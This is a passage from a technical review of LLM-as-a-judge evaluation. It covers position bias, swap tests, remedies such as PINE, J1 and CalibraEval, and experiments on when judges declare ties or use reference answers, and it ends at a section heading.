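A swap test shows whether a judge's verdict depends on the order of the answers. It requires a second call to the judge but no answer key or human votes. When one answer in each pair is right and the other wrong, the test also puts an upper limit on the judge's accuracy. A judge that gives different verdicts in the two orders can be right in at most one of them, so its accuracy, averaged over both orders, is at most 1 minus half the flip rate. This limit is 81% for GPT-4o-mini, which changed its verdict on 38% of JudgeBench pairs, and nearly 99% for Claude Opus 4.6.

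Consistency after a swap does not guarantee any minimum accuracy. The 2023 judges were most consistent on math questions, where Zheng and colleagues also found them prone to accept wrong answers. A judge that always picked the longer answer would reach the same verdicts after a swap, even when the shorter answer was correct.

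## What causes order effects and what reduces them

Order effects have three main explanations: language models process text from left to right, they pick up habits from their training data, and they may favor certain answer labels. In 2023, Zheng and colleagues suspected the first two but tested only the third. Researchers have since shown how order affects a model's calculations, but it is less clear why some judges favor the first answer and others the second.

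### Attention and position encoding

A language model divides text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and represents each token as a list of numbers. A mechanism called attention updates each token's numbers using information from other tokens. In nearly all current models attention is causal, meaning that a token can use information only from the tokens before it. A judge can therefore use the first answer when it processes the second, but not the reverse. The model also encodes each token's position, and the most popular method, rotary position embedding, tends to weaken attention between distant tokens.

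Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Eliminating Position Bias of Language Models*, identified causal attention and position encoding as the only two operations that introduce position bias in a transformer, the standard design for language models. To find the direction of each effect, they gave Llama 3 8B a question and 20 documents, one of which contained the answer, and varied that document's place. They ran the model normally and again with attention between documents switched off. Causal attention generally favored distant documents, and position encoding favored nearby ones. In a judge's prompt, causal attention would help the answer shown first, and position encoding would help the answer closest to the verdict. Judges could therefore favor different positions, depending on which effect is stronger.

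Wang and colleagues also built PINE, a method that makes the output independent of the answer order. It lets the tokens in the two answers attend to each other, but keeps left-to-right attention within each answer so that the model can still follow the word order. PINE also replaces the answers' original positions with ones based on relevance. For each part of the text, it measures the attention to each answer without using position, then treats the one that receives more attention as nearer. PINE makes both changes in every layer, so no step depends on the original order.

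PINE improved results on pairs of answers to reasoning problems by 8 to 10 percentage points without training. With it, Llama 3 70B outperformed GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o on the reasoning part of RewardBench, a collection of answer pairs with known preferences. PINE should add only modest computation when there are two answers, but it can't be used with a judge available only through an API, because it requires access to the model's internal calculations.

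PINE's guarantee applies when two blocks of text swap places and their contents stay the same. In the usual swap test, the answer that moves to first place also gets the label "Assistant A", which changes its block. A judge that favors that label could still change its verdict.

Studies of other tasks also find position bias inside the model. *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts* (2026) gave models contradictory pieces of evidence and compared their internal activity with a reference built from each piece alone. The bias appeared in every layer, which suggests that it does not arise only at the last step, when the model produces its output. For long inputs, a review in *Position Bias Correction is Insufficient for One-Pass Attention Sorting* (2026) describes a U-shaped pattern in which models give the most attention to text at the beginning and end, whether or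 not it is relevant. That pattern doesn't predict which of two answers will win, since there is one near each end.

### Labels and training

A 2023 test renamed the answers to separate the effect of an answer's position from that of its name, and Claude-v1 went from favoring the first answer to favoring the second. Renaming would have left a bias based only on position unchanged and completely reversed one based only on names.

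A rough calculation can separate the effect of position from the effect of the name, assuming that the test only swapped the names and that the two effects add up. The share of pairs on which Claude-v1 favored the first answer, minus the share on which it favored the second, went from 75 points to −17.5 after the renaming. Half the sum of these figures, about 29 points, is the effect of position, and half the difference, about 46 points, is the effect of the name. The same calculation gives 41 points for position and 8 for the name with GPT-3.5, and 24 and 1 with GPT-4. Claude-v1's order consistency may have risen from 23.8% to 56.2% because name and position favored different answers after the renaming and partly canceled out, even if the model became no less sensitive to either.

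Labels still affect newer judges. James Padolsey's *LLM Judges Are Unreliable* reports that "Response B" won about 61% of the time across eight models. Labels without a natural order, such as "ID_123", reduced this bias by 4 to 7 percentage points but often did not remove it. Padolsey works at the Collective Intelligence Project, which publishes software for testing judges for bias.

The evidence that models learn position bias in training is indirect. Most models share causal attention and some form of position encoding, yet their position biases differ widely. *BayesJudge* had three recent models compare pairs of news summaries in both orders. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave inconsistent verdicts on 908 pairs. It chose whichever summary came second both times on 794 of them, and whichever came first both times on only one. GPT-4o-mini was inconsistent on 329 pairs and also mostly favored the second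 summary. DeepSeek-V4-Flash was inconsistent on 142 pairs, with a much weaker bias. In the paper's statistical model, the odds of choosing the second of two equally good summaries were about 10 to 1 for Claude Haiku 4.5, 1.8 to 1 for GPT-4o-mini and 1.1 to 1 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

A model's preference for one answer position can vary between experiments. In Norman and colleagues' experiment, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed its verdict on only 12% of MT-Bench pairs when the answers were swapped. The summaries may have been harder to tell apart than the MT-Bench answers, but the prompts also differed, so it is unclear from these results which mattered more.

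Further training can considerably change a judge's sensitivity to order. Zheng and colleagues trained Vicuna-13B on 20,000 votes from Chatbot Arena to choose among three labels instead of writing out a verdict. Its order consistency rose from 15.0% with the default prompt to 65.0%, partly because it no longer gave unreadable replies. This shows that training affects how strongly a model responds to order, but it doesn't identify which of the model's original training data produced its preference for one position. A direct way to test this would be to train otherwise identical models on data that differ in how often the better option comes first.

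### Changing the prompt

The easiest remedy is to rewrite the prompt. Zheng and colleagues tried several versions on the same 80 pairs of similar answers. One asked for a score for each answer instead of a winner. A shorter one left out instructions such as the warning against position bias and the request to explain before deciding. Another added three worked examples, one where the first answer won, one where the second won, and one where they tied. The table gives order consistency for each version.

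| Judge | Default | Renamed assistants | Two scores | Short prompt | Three examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude-v1 | 23.8% | 56.2% | 20.0% | 22.5% | 63.7% |
| GPT-3.5 | 46.2% | 51.2% | 55.0% | 38.8% | 55.0% |
| GPT-4 | 65.0% | 66.2% | 51.2% | 62.5% | 77.5% |

Asking for scores made GPT-3.5 more consistent and GPT-4 less consistent. With the short prompt, which omits the warning and the explanation, GPT-4 was consistent on only two fewer pairs out of 80. That difference could easily be chance, so it is weak evidence that including both made GPT-4 more consistent.

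Later tests of the warning alone are discouraging. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *CalibraEval*, added almost the same wording to the prompts of six judges and measured how consistently each judge chose when positions and labels changed. Their measure was Fleiss's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, scaled so that 100 is perfect agreement. Averaged over three benchmarks, the warning lowered kappa for five of the six judges. Qwen-14B fell from 28.7 to 15.9, while GPT-4o barely changed, from 78.1 to 77.6. Padolsey found that with the labels "(A)" and "(B)", an instruction to avoid position bias increased the lean toward the second option by more than 5 percentage points. The same instruction had different effects with other labels. One possible reason is that the warning makes a model overcorrect, choosing the first option less often regardless of quality. A developer who adds such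 a warning should run a swap test with and without it.

#### Reasoning before the verdict

Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, asked GPT-4 Turbo to compare three closely matched models on 805 instructions. When it had to choose immediately, swapping the order of the answers left all three verdicts unchanged on 217 instructions. That number rose to 301 when it reasoned first, but fell to 210 when a tie option was also added.

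Reasoning first also made GPT-4 Turbo's preferences non-transitive more often. Preferences are non-transitive if, for example, a judge prefers model A to B and B to C, but does not prefer A to C. The number of instructions with such conflicts rose from 68 to 153.

By another measure, reasoning makes position bias worse. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, found that it increased the number of severe cases, which depend on how strongly the judge favors each choice. Xu and colleagues instead counted how often the preferred answer changed, so both results can be true. After reasoning, a judge tends to put nearly all its probability on one verdict. It may then change its verdict less often when the answers are swapped, but be nearly certain of both conflicting verdicts when it does.

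#### Worked examples

The three worked examples improved every judge in 2023. Without them, GPT-4 favored the first answer in most of its inconsistent pairs. With them, the split was almost even, at 10.0% for the first answer and 12.5% for the second, while GPT-3.5 went from favoring the first answer to favoring the second.

Adding examples to the prompt raised GPT-4's consistency by 12.5 percentage points, but its agreement with people stayed about the same. The example of a tie may have led GPT-4 to declare ties on near-equal pairs, which would make it more consistent without making it better at telling answers apart. The longer prompt also made each call four times as expensive, whereas judging a pair in both orders only doubles the cost. Zheng and colleagues kept the prompt without examples.

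### Training a judge to be consistent

A developer who can train the judge can reward it for ignoring the order of the answers. Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *J1*, did this with reinforcement learning, in which a model produces many attempts and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. The judge writes out its reasoning and then names a winner. Each training batch includes both orders of each pair. Under the consistency reward, the judge earns a point only if it picks the better answer in both orders, so a judge that always chooses the first answer earns nothing.

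To get pairs of answers in which the better one is known, Whitehouse and colleagues created 22,000 pairs without human labels. For 5,000 math problems, they paired a correct solution with an incorrect one. For 17,000 ordinary chat requests, they had a model distort the request and answer the distorted version, then used that answer as the worse answer to the original request. The chat labels are less certain, since an answer to a distorted request could still be a good answer to the original.

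The tests of the judges used JudgeBench and FollowBenchEval, which checks whether answers meet detailed instructions. A pair counted as correct only if the judge chose the right answer in both orders, so random guessing would score 25%.

| Judge | JudgeBench | FollowBenchEval |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, before training | 32.3% | 30.2% |
| J1, trained from Llama 3.1 8B | 42.0% | 48.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, before training | 48.6% | 52.2% |
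| J1, trained from Llama 3.3 70B | 60.0% | 69.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 68.9% | 71.7% |

The gains are large, but they reflect better judgment as well as lower sensitivity to order. DeepSeek-R1, a much larger general reasoning model, did even better on both tests. The judge needs to be trained only once and can then assess each new pair with a single call. Whitehouse and colleagues also used the same pairs to train a version that scores each answer alone, which avoids order effects altogether.

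### Canceling the effect

Judging each pair in both orders gives each answer one turn in each position, so a constant lean toward one position cancels out in the average, although the judge remains just as sensitive to order. This is enough for a win rate over many questions but less satisfactory when each verdict has consequences, as when a model is trained on a judge's feedback. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) lists position bias as an inherent weakness in that setting.

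#### Averaging probabilities

The swap rule discards information about how strongly the judge preferred each answer. Before a model outputs a verdict, it assigns a probability to each option. Suppose it gives answer X a 90% probability when X comes first and 40% when X comes second. The two verdicts disagree, so the swap rule records a tie. Averaging the two probabilities instead gives X 65%, which makes it the winner.

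Wang, Zhang and Choi tested this with Llama 3.1 8B, which could declare a tie and reasoned before giving its verdict. Averaging the probabilities before choosing a verdict raised accuracy from 56.7% to 73.1% on RewardBench and from 57.5% to 78.1% on MT-Bench pairs where the human votes were unanimous. A tie earned half a point, so breaking ties at random would have produced no gain on average. The improvement shows that the probabilities contained information about which answer was better, even when the two verdicts disagreed.

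Forcing a winner also raised the judge's mean squared error on RewardBench, a measure that penalizes confident mistakes most, from 0.240 to 0.265. Reporting the averaged preference as a number, without naming a winner, lowered the error to 0.222. Averaging helps stronger judges less. With GPT-4o and no tie option, it improved accuracy by at most one percentage point. The method still takes two calls and requires a model whose probabilities the developer can read.

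#### Calibration without labels

CalibraEval tries to learn a correction once and apply it to later verdicts. For each pair in a sample, the judge gives the probability of choosing label A in three arrangements: the default one (s₀), one in which the answers trade places but keep their labels (s₁), and one in which they stay in place but trade labels (s₂). The method then looks for a function g that converts these probabilities into corrected ones by minimizing the sum of the following expression over the sample:

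[g(s₀) + g(s₂) − 1]² + [g(s₀) − g(s₁)]² − λ[g(s₀) − g(s₂)]²

The first term is zero when the preference for an answer stays the same after its label changes, and the second is zero when the preference stays the same after its position changes. A function that always returned 0.5 would make both terms zero, but it would treat every pair as even. The third term prevents this by rewarding different values for the two answers, and λ, set to 0.5, controls its weight. The method requires no human labels.

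The function must also keep the probabilities in their original order, so for a single verdict it only moves the cutoff. If a judge gives label A an 80% chance when the answers are equally good, A's probability must exceed 80% for A to win. This can correct a steady lean toward one label, but not a lean whose direction varies from pair to pair.

Li and colleagues found that CalibraEval raised average kappa for all six judges. The gain was 8 points for Llama 3 8B, 5 for ChatGPT (GPT-3.5 Turbo) and only 0.4 for GPT-4o, which was already consistent. For ChatGPT, estimating the function from 10% of the test data gave more than 85% of the full improvement. Each pair in that sample needs three calls, but later pairs from the same task need only one.

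#### Both orders or a random order

Xu and colleagues compared judging in both orders with choosing one order at random. With GPT-4 Turbo as judge, averaging its probabilities over both orders reduced non-transitive cases by 17% to 44%, with the smallest reduction when the three models being compared were closely matched. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, using both orders slightly increased non-transitive cases. Its preferences depended so heavily on position that swapping the answers often reversed its choice, and the two probabilities averaged to nearly 50%. Xu and colleagues treated averages between 47.5% and 52.5% as ties, and these ties created new non-transitive cases.

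In a comparison of win rates among 20 models, the deviation from transitivity was about a third higher when each pair of answers was judged once in random order than when it was judged twice in each order. However, the second method used four times as many calls, so some of its advantage may come from repetition.

On a fixed budget, whether to judge each question in both orders or judge more questions once each, in random order, depends on whether more questions are available. Suppose that two models are evenly matched and the judge always names a winner, gives the same verdict whenever it sees the same prompt, and changes its verdict on 10% of pairs after a swap. With 1,000 calls, judging 500 questions in both orders gives a win rate with a standard error of 2.1 percentage points, while judging 1,000 questions once each in random order gives a standard error of 1.6 points. Under these assumptions,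 random ordering is more precise whenever the flip rate is below 50%, because a new question adds more information than a second verdict on an old one. However, generating answers to the extra questions also costs money.

### Why consistency can rise without accuracy

When one answer is right and the other wrong, a judge that picks a different winner after a swap already has an accuracy of 50% on that pair. If a remedy makes some of these pairs consistent and leaves the other verdicts alone, accuracy averaged over both orders changes as follows:

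change in accuracy = share of pairs made consistent × (accuracy on those pairs − ½)

Suppose the flip rate falls from 30% to 10%. If the judge is right on 70% of the newly consistent pairs, its accuracy rises by 4 percentage points. Its accuracy stays the same if it is right on half of them and falls by 2 points if it is right on 40%.

Another bias can decide the result once the effect of order cancels out. When Xu and colleagues removed the range of averages that counted as ties, GPT-3.5 Turbo's share of non-transitive cases fell from 21–23% to 2% or less. They suspected that other fixed biases, such as a preference for long answers, were deciding the close comparisons. Such a preference could explain the drop, because always choosing the longest answer produces transitive rankings.

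Accuracy often rises with consistency, but by less. On RewardBench, CalibraEval raised ChatGPT's kappa from 20.1 to 32.0 and its accuracy from 65.3% to 67.1%. On MT-Bench, kappa rose from 37.3 to 39.7 and accuracy from 72.7% to 73.0%.

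## Experiments on when judges declare a tie

A judge may declare a tie because the two answers are equally good, because it cannot tell which is better, or because its instructions discourage it from choosing. The verdict alone doesn't show which reason applies, so researchers use pairs whose difference in quality they already know, or give a judge several prompts for the same pairs. The swap rule also creates ties from conflicting verdicts, but in those cases the judge named a winner at least once.

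### Identical and nearly identical answers

The easiest test is to give the judge two copies of the same answer. Zheng and colleagues found that their 2023 judges always declared a tie. In *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*, two newer judges also tied every time, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 1,200 comparisons and DeepSeek V4-Flash in 400. These results show that a judge can use the tie option, but recognizing identical text doesn't require judging its quality.

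When the two answers were worded differently, the 2023 judges often named a winner. GPT-4 changed its verdict after the swap on 28 of the 80 pairs of similar GPT-3.5 answers, so it named a winner in at least one order on each of those 28. Claude-v1 did so on 60 or more of the 80 pairs. Some of these verdicts may have been correct, since one answer may have been slightly better than the other.

Zheng and colleagues also built pairs in which one answer was longer but no more informative. They took 23 answers that contained a numbered list, had GPT-4 rephrase the list without adding anything, and inserted the new version before the original, so that every point appeared twice. A judge failed if it preferred the longer answer. Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 each failed on 21 of the 23 pairs and GPT-4 failed on 2, although all three had recognized exact copies every time.

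### TraceJudgeBench

Many AI systems now search documents before they answer and cite them with source titles, passage numbers or quoted evidence. Citations can help a reader check an answer, but they can also make it look better supported than it is. A developer might therefore tell the judge to ignore citations. Zhao, Wang and Chen built TraceJudgeBench, presented in *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*, to test whether this instruction also makes a judge overlook real differences in quality.

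The pairs come from HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one source, and FinQA, whose questions require calculations with financial data. In each pair described here, one answer is plain and the other displays citations.

In 400 pairs, half from each collection, the two answers have equal content, so the right verdict is a tie. In one pair, the question is whether Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood had the same nationality. Both answers are "yes" with the same evidence, but one then repeats that evidence in a block of citations.

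In another 100 HotpotQA pairs, the plain answer is slightly more specific in its reasoning. Two people judged these pairs without knowing which verdict to expect. At least one of them declared a tie on 96 pairs, and both preferred the plain answer on only one pair.

The last 100 HotpotQA pairs have a moderate quality gap. Both answers reach the correct conclusion, but the cited one omits or weakens a necessary step. For example, both name Coahuila, Mexico, as the place where descendants of the Black Seminoles settled. The plain answer gives evidence about a group called the Mascogos and explains their link to the Black Seminoles, which the cited answer omits. The two people agreed on all 100 pairs, preferring the plain answer on 91 and declaring a tie on 9. Another 50 FinQA pairs have a similar gap, with a step missing from the calculation.

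#### Five prompts

Each judge compared the graded pairs in both orders under five prompts, which became stricter about presentation.

| Prompt | Instruction to the judge |
|---|---|
| Plain | Choose the better answer overall, or declare a tie if they are equally good. |
| Warning | Do not prefer an answer merely because it looks cited or sourced. |
| Ignore citations | Disregard citation formatting, length and polish unless they affect correctness or necessary information. |
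| Correctness first | Compare correctness first. If it is equal, let relevant support and reasoning decide, but not presentation. |
| Strict | Declare a tie if both answers reach the same correct conclusion and differ only in presentation, supporting detail or the specificity of their reasoning. |

Under the plain prompt, GPT-5.5 chose the cited version of equivalent HotpotQA answers in 85.8% of comparisons and declared a tie in the rest. Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the cited version in 50.9% and DeepSeek V4-Flash in 47.2%. The results on FinQA were similar. Zhao and colleagues also collected 1,000 pairs of more natural answers that reached the same conclusion but displayed sources differently. GPT-5.5 preferred the answer that looked cited in 93.5% of these comparisons, while the other two judges each did so in less than a quarter.

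Extra length doesn't explain the preference, because the judges chose the shorter answer in at least 92% of comparisons when the longer one had padding instead of citations. Answers with source labels but without the full evidence won 58.8% of comparisons with GPT-5.5 as judge, 28.2% with Claude and 9.5% with DeepSeek. GPT-5.5's preference differed by only 2.7 percentage points between the two answer orders.

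Stricter instructions removed the preference for cited answers. When the two answers had equal content, all three judges declared a tie in every comparison under the strict wording. When the answers differed slightly, GPT-5.5 chose the less specific cited answer in 50.5% of comparisons under the plain prompt and in none with the warning alone. Its share of ties rose from 32.2% to 78.5% with the warning and to 99.5% with the instruction to ignore citations. People also mostly declared ties on these pairs, so the additional ties look reasonable.

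The moderate-gap pairs show the drawback of the stricter instructions. The table gives the share of these comparisons in which each judge chose the better answer, and nearly all the others were ties. The last column is for a two-step method that hides the citations from the judge.

| Judge | Plain | Warning | Ignore citations | Correctness first | Strict | Two-step method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
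| GPT-5.5 | 100.0% | 100.0% | 99.0% | 99.0% | 2.0% | 99.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100.0% | 97.5% | 91.0% | 71.5% | 11.0% | 100.0% |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 99.5% | 96.5% | 82.5% | 79.0% | 15.0% | 97.0% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 99.5% | 97.5% | 89.5% | 90.0% | 25.5% | 98.5% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 100.0% | 99.5% | 97.0% | 43.0% | 52.0% | 96.5% |

GPT-5.5's score fell from 99.0% to 2.0% because it followed the strict prompt, which tells judges to disregard differences in supporting detail, such as a missing supporting step. It could still tell these answers apart. Zhao and colleagues describe the strict prompt as a stress test and don't recommend it for ordinary use.

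The correctness-first prompt gives better evidence of an unintended loss, because it explicitly allows the judge to prefer the better-supported answer. Claude still tied in 28.5% of comparisons and DeepSeek in 21.0%. Of the 100 pairs, Claude tied on 42 in at least one order and DeepSeek on 33, but people had tied on only 5 of the pairs in each group. Claude's 57 ties across both orders imply that it tied in only one order on 27 pairs, so the order of the answers often determined whether it named a winner.

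Small changes in wording can affect the results. In a further check on the FinQA pairs, Claude chose the better answer in 91% of comparisons and never tied when given a reworded correctness-first prompt. With a version that required a tie whenever the final answers matched, it tied every time. Results also varied with the questions, as DeepSeek chose the better answer in 79.0% of the HotpotQA comparisons under the correctness-first prompt but in 46% of the FinQA comparisons.

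On a separate set of 150 pairs, each with one correct answer and one plainly wrong one, the judges' accuracy stayed at or above 93% in the reported tests. A developer who checked a new prompt only on equivalent answers and obvious errors would therefore miss the judges' worse performance on pairs with a moderate gap in quality.

#### The two-step method

Zhao and colleagues' method, TRACE, calls the judge twice. In the first call, the judge receives both answers and turns each into a record with fixed fields for the final answer, supporting facts, links in the reasoning, missing or weakened support, unsupported claims and remaining uncertainty. The records leave out source titles, document labels and other signs of citation. In the second, the judge compares the two records without seeing the original answers.

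The choice of fields matters. An earlier version of the method kept only information about correctness and could lose differences in support. With the full version, the three commercial judges again chose the better answer at least 97% of the time on HotpotQA and at least 98% on FinQA.

TRACE also prevented most of the spurious wins for cited answers. In 400 comparisons of complete answers with and without citations, GPT-5.5 chose the cited answer 371 times under the plain prompt and tied every time under TRACE. DeepSeek tied in 372 of 400 comparisons under TRACE and chose the cited answer in 23. These verdicts affect rankings. In a small tournament among four kinds of answer, GPT-5.5 under the plain prompt scored complete answers 98.2 out of 100 with citations and 66.6 without. Under TRACE, the scores were 83.2 and 83.0.

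TRACE uses about four times as many tokens as a single call and costs 5.3 to 5.9 times as much. With GPT-5.5, it cost $18.60 to $21.60 per 1,000 comparisons, or about four cents to judge one pair in both orders. Claude and DeepSeek gained more from TRACE than GPT-5.5, which had little room to improve on these pairs. With the one-call instruction to ignore citations, GPT-5.5 already chose the better answer in 99.0% of moderate-gap comparisons and declared a tie in 99.5% of those with a slight difference.

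The high scores under TRACE may overstate how well it would work elsewhere. Zhao and colleagues made many of the pairs from templates, so a judge may be able to recognize the altered answer without following the reasoning. The first call also records missing support, so it may decide the comparison before the second call. And because the worse answer in the moderate-gap pairs is always the one with citations, a judge biased against citations would do well on them. Pairs with the defect in the answer without citations would be a harder test.

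### Ties that hide a difference

A judge that declares a tie may still choose correctly when asked in another way. The clearest evidence is Eddie Landesberg's test of GPT-5 on 7,000 pairs of answers in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*. In 3,662 of the pairs, GPT-5 gave both answers the same score when it scored them separately, but the reference label, a stored measure of each answer's quality, favored one. When GPT-5 compared the answers in these pairs directly, it picked a winner 97.9% of the time, with an accuracy of 78.5%.

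Accuracy rose with the gap between the reference labels, from 66.3% on pairs with close labels to 94.1% on pairs with labels far apart. When each tie was counted as half right, as if decided by a coin flip, direct comparison raised accuracy on the full set from 60.5% to 80.6%. The full set includes 500 easy pairs in which one answer was deliberately unhelpful, so overall accuracy is higher than it would be on close pairs alone.

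Direct comparison also produced winners on pairs with equal reference labels. The separate scores tied on about 4,190 pairs, so the labels must have been equal on roughly 520 of them. GPT-5 declared only about 270 ties in all, and about 80 of those were on pairs with a reference preference. It therefore named a winner on more than half of the 520 pairs, even though its prompt allowed a tie. Equal labels don't prove that two answers are equally good, but a judge that declares so few ties will seldom identify pairs that are.

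Other judges declare far more ties. *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026) examined how well judges distinguish passages of different relevance to a search. The judges declared ties on about 24% to more than 45% of pairs, and more often when the two passages were closer in quality. When they did choose a passage, every judge was right more than 85% of the time, and one Qwen model reached 93%. Their main weakness was declaring a tie when one passage was better. Their confidence was nearly the same for right and wrong choices, so it didn't help identify errors.

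Leaving ties out of an accuracy figure can therefore make a judge look better if it avoids difficult pairs. A judge that ties on 45% of pairs and is right on 85% of the others picks the better answer on only 47% of all pairs. A judge that never ties and is right on 70% of pairs picks the better answer more often, but it is also wrong on 30% of pairs, compared with about 8% for the first judge. Which judge is preferable depends on whether a wrong choice is worse than no choice.

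Human ties can also hide differences too small for the scoring scale to show. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) uses ASAP 2.0, a set of student essays that people scored in whole numbers. Pairs with equal scores made up 28.2% of the total, and all six judges tested were less consistent on them than on pairs with different scores. Gemma 3 12B had a consistency of 0.78 when the human scores were equal, 0.81 when they were one point apart and 0.95 when they were at least two points apart. For GPT-5.4-mini, the figures were 0.62, 0.73 and 0.84.

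Removing the tied pairs raised the correlation between each judge's ranking and the human one by 0.01 to 0.06. *Pair Difficulty Matters* suggests that this removed noise. A judge's choice on a tied pair may still be right, but the human scores cannot confirm it.

### Predicting human ties

*How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) found in Chatbot Arena data that people tend to declare ties when two models are closely matched. In *Chatbot Arena Meets Nuggets*, Sharifymoghaddam, Upadhyay and colleagues (2025) tested whether GPT-4.1 declares ties on the same individual pairs as people do. They used 5,103 single-question battles from Search Arena, where visitors compare systems that search the web. About 32% of the human votes were ties, including those that rated both answers bad, while GPT-4.1 declared a tie in 4.25% of battles.

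GPT-4.1 reproduced only about 9% of the human ties, according to a rough estimate from the published counts. People chose a winner in 3,475 battles and declared a tie in 1,628. In the battles where people chose a winner, GPT-4.1 chose the same answer in 2,298 and the other answer in 1,102, which leaves about 75 ties. It declared about 217 ties in total, so about 140 of them matched human ties. That is about two-thirds of its ties, about twice the share expected if it had declared ties at random.

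The prompt may account for part of the gap. GPT-4.1's instructions were to declare a tie if both answers cited the same sources and offered nearly identical information. Many human ties would not meet that description, because two bad answers can have different faults and two good ones can draw on different sources. A prompt that mentioned those cases might have produced more ties, but Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues don't report testing one.

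They compared the judge with a method that counts facts. GPT-4.1 first listed the facts that an answer should contain, then checked which of them each answer supported. The answer with the higher score won, but a difference of 0.07 or less on a scale from 0 to 1 counted as a tie. This method disagreed with people about the winner in 817 battles, compared with 1,102 for direct judging. But it also agreed with them about the winner in fewer battles, 1,862 compared with 2,298. Excluding ties, it agreed with people in 69.5% of battles, compared with 67.6% for direct judging. Most of the reduction in opposite choices therefore came from declaring more ties.

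A developer can also change the number of ties after the judge has finished by adjusting the margin. Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues tried margins from 0.05 to 0.15 and chose 0.07 because it divided the human ties most evenly among wins for one answer, wins for the other, and ties. With that margin, the method would still reproduce only about a third of the human ties. A wider margin would reproduce more of them but would also produce more ties where people had a preference.

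### Judging with and without a tie option

Few experiments add or remove the tie option while keeping the pairs the same. One, in *Language Model Council* (2024), used 20 judges and three replies to a person who had fallen out with a best friend. Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4o each wrote one reply, and the third was a deliberately generic expression of sympathy.

Each judge repeated its comparisons ten times in each order, with and without a tie option. At a temperature of 0, removing the tie option had a negligible effect on order consistency, and at some higher temperatures it improved consistency slightly. Adding finer choices, such as "much better", had a larger effect, lowering average consistency from 0.91 to 0.80, even though a change from "better" to "much better" for the same reply did not count as inconsistent.

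Three replies to one request are too few for a general conclusion, and the generic reply made some of the comparisons easy. In its main experiment, *Language Model Council* used the finer choices without a tie on a much larger set of replies to emotional dilemmas. The average judge was inconsistent on 50.9% of pairs, favoring the first reply on 30.0% and the second on 20.9%. The small test is therefore weak evidence of what a tie option would do on pairs that judges find difficult.

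A tie option can also lower a judge's order consistency without making its judgment worse. A judge with a weak preference may pick the same winner in both orders when it has to choose one, but pick a winner in one order and declare a tie in the other when ties are allowed, which counts as a change. A judge that picks at random also gives matching verdicts less often with a tie option, on a third of pairs instead of half.

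The small test in *Language Model Council* measured how stable the verdicts were, so it doesn't settle whether a tie option makes a judge more accurate. Testing that would require verdicts on the same pairs with and without a tie option, and a trusted label for each pair. A fair comparison would also have to credit forced choices when a weak preference proves right, and credit ties when the two answers are equally good.

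#### Reasons for allowing ties

Several researchers allow ties because a forced choice can be arbitrary. *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection* (2026) describes a method for choosing among several solutions. Its judge may report no preference, since two solutions can be equally right or equally wrong and a forced choice would add noise. However, the method picks a winner at random when the judge's preferences disagree between the two orders of the solutions, which reintroduces some of that noise.

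Ramaswamy, Demeure and Rrapaj (2025), in *Model Consistency as a Cheap yet Predictive Proxy for LLM Elo Scores*, likewise argue that forced choices artificially inflate variance, but their own measure does not show this effect. They count each tie as half a win when calculating a model's win rate p, then use p(1 − p) as the variance. If a judge picked a winner at random instead of declaring a tie, each model would still win half of those cases on average, so the expected value of p would be the same.

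Allowing ties reduces the random error in the win rate. Suppose a judge cannot choose on 30 of 100 pairs. Scoring those pairs as ties, with half a win for each side, adds no randomness, whereas deciding them by coin toss adds variation with a standard deviation of about 2.7 percentage points. A judge that must choose may instead favor the answer in one position, which adds bias rather than noise. Averaging the results from both answer orders cancels this bias if it is steady.

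A forced choice also discards information that later analysis can't recover. *BayesJudge* includes a proof of this, which rests on a simple equation:

share of choices for A = share that truly prefer A + a × share that are truly ties

Here, a is the fraction of true ties that end up as choices for A. Suppose that A receives 60% of the forced choices. The judge may prefer A on 60% of pairs and B on 40%, with no ties. Or it may prefer A on 35% and B on 15%, and choose either with equal probability on the remaining 50%. Both cases produce the same 60–40 split, so collecting more forced choices cannot distinguish them.

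The same loss can mislead a developer who uses human labels to select a judge. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) compares a forced choice with a format in which raters mark every option they consider reasonable. If a person and a judge both find two options acceptable but each has to pick one, they may pick differently and appear to disagree. Another judge may agree with the person more often only because it resolves such cases in the same way.

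Guerdan and colleagues tested five commercial models as judges of whether online comments were toxic. The judge ranked best by common validation methods performed 34% worse than the one selected by a method that allowed for several reasonable labels. The judges rated single comments, so the effect may differ in size for pairs of answers. For pairs, adding a tie option would solve the problem only if raters were told to use it whenever either preference would be reasonable. The default MT-Bench prompt doesn't include this instruction, so one rater may declare a tie because the answers are equal and another because either preference would be reasonable.

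## Experiments with reference answers for math questions

A judge can approve a wrong answer to a math problem it can solve. In an example from Zheng and colleagues, a customer buys five science fiction novels at $20 each, three history books at $30 each and two philosophy books at $45 each, for a total of $280. One assistant answered $115 and the other $295. GPT-4, judging with the default prompt, correctly calculated subtotals of $100, $90 and $90, but then added them up to $295 and declared the second assistant correct. When given the question without any answers to judge, GPT-4 found the right total.

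GPT-4 made a similar mistake on a logic question. Two assistants were told that oranges cost more than apples and less than bananas, and were asked whether it follows that bananas cost more than both. Both wrongly said that it doesn't. As the judge, GPT-4 called both answers accurate and chose the second for its clearer explanation, although it answered the question correctly when asked separately. Zheng and colleagues concluded that the answers in the prompt had misled the judge, and found the same weakness in GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1.

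Judging in both orders doesn't reliably catch such errors, because the wrong total is in the prompt whichever answer comes first. The judge needs a way to check correctness that doesn't depend on the answers it is comparing.

### Solving the problem before judging

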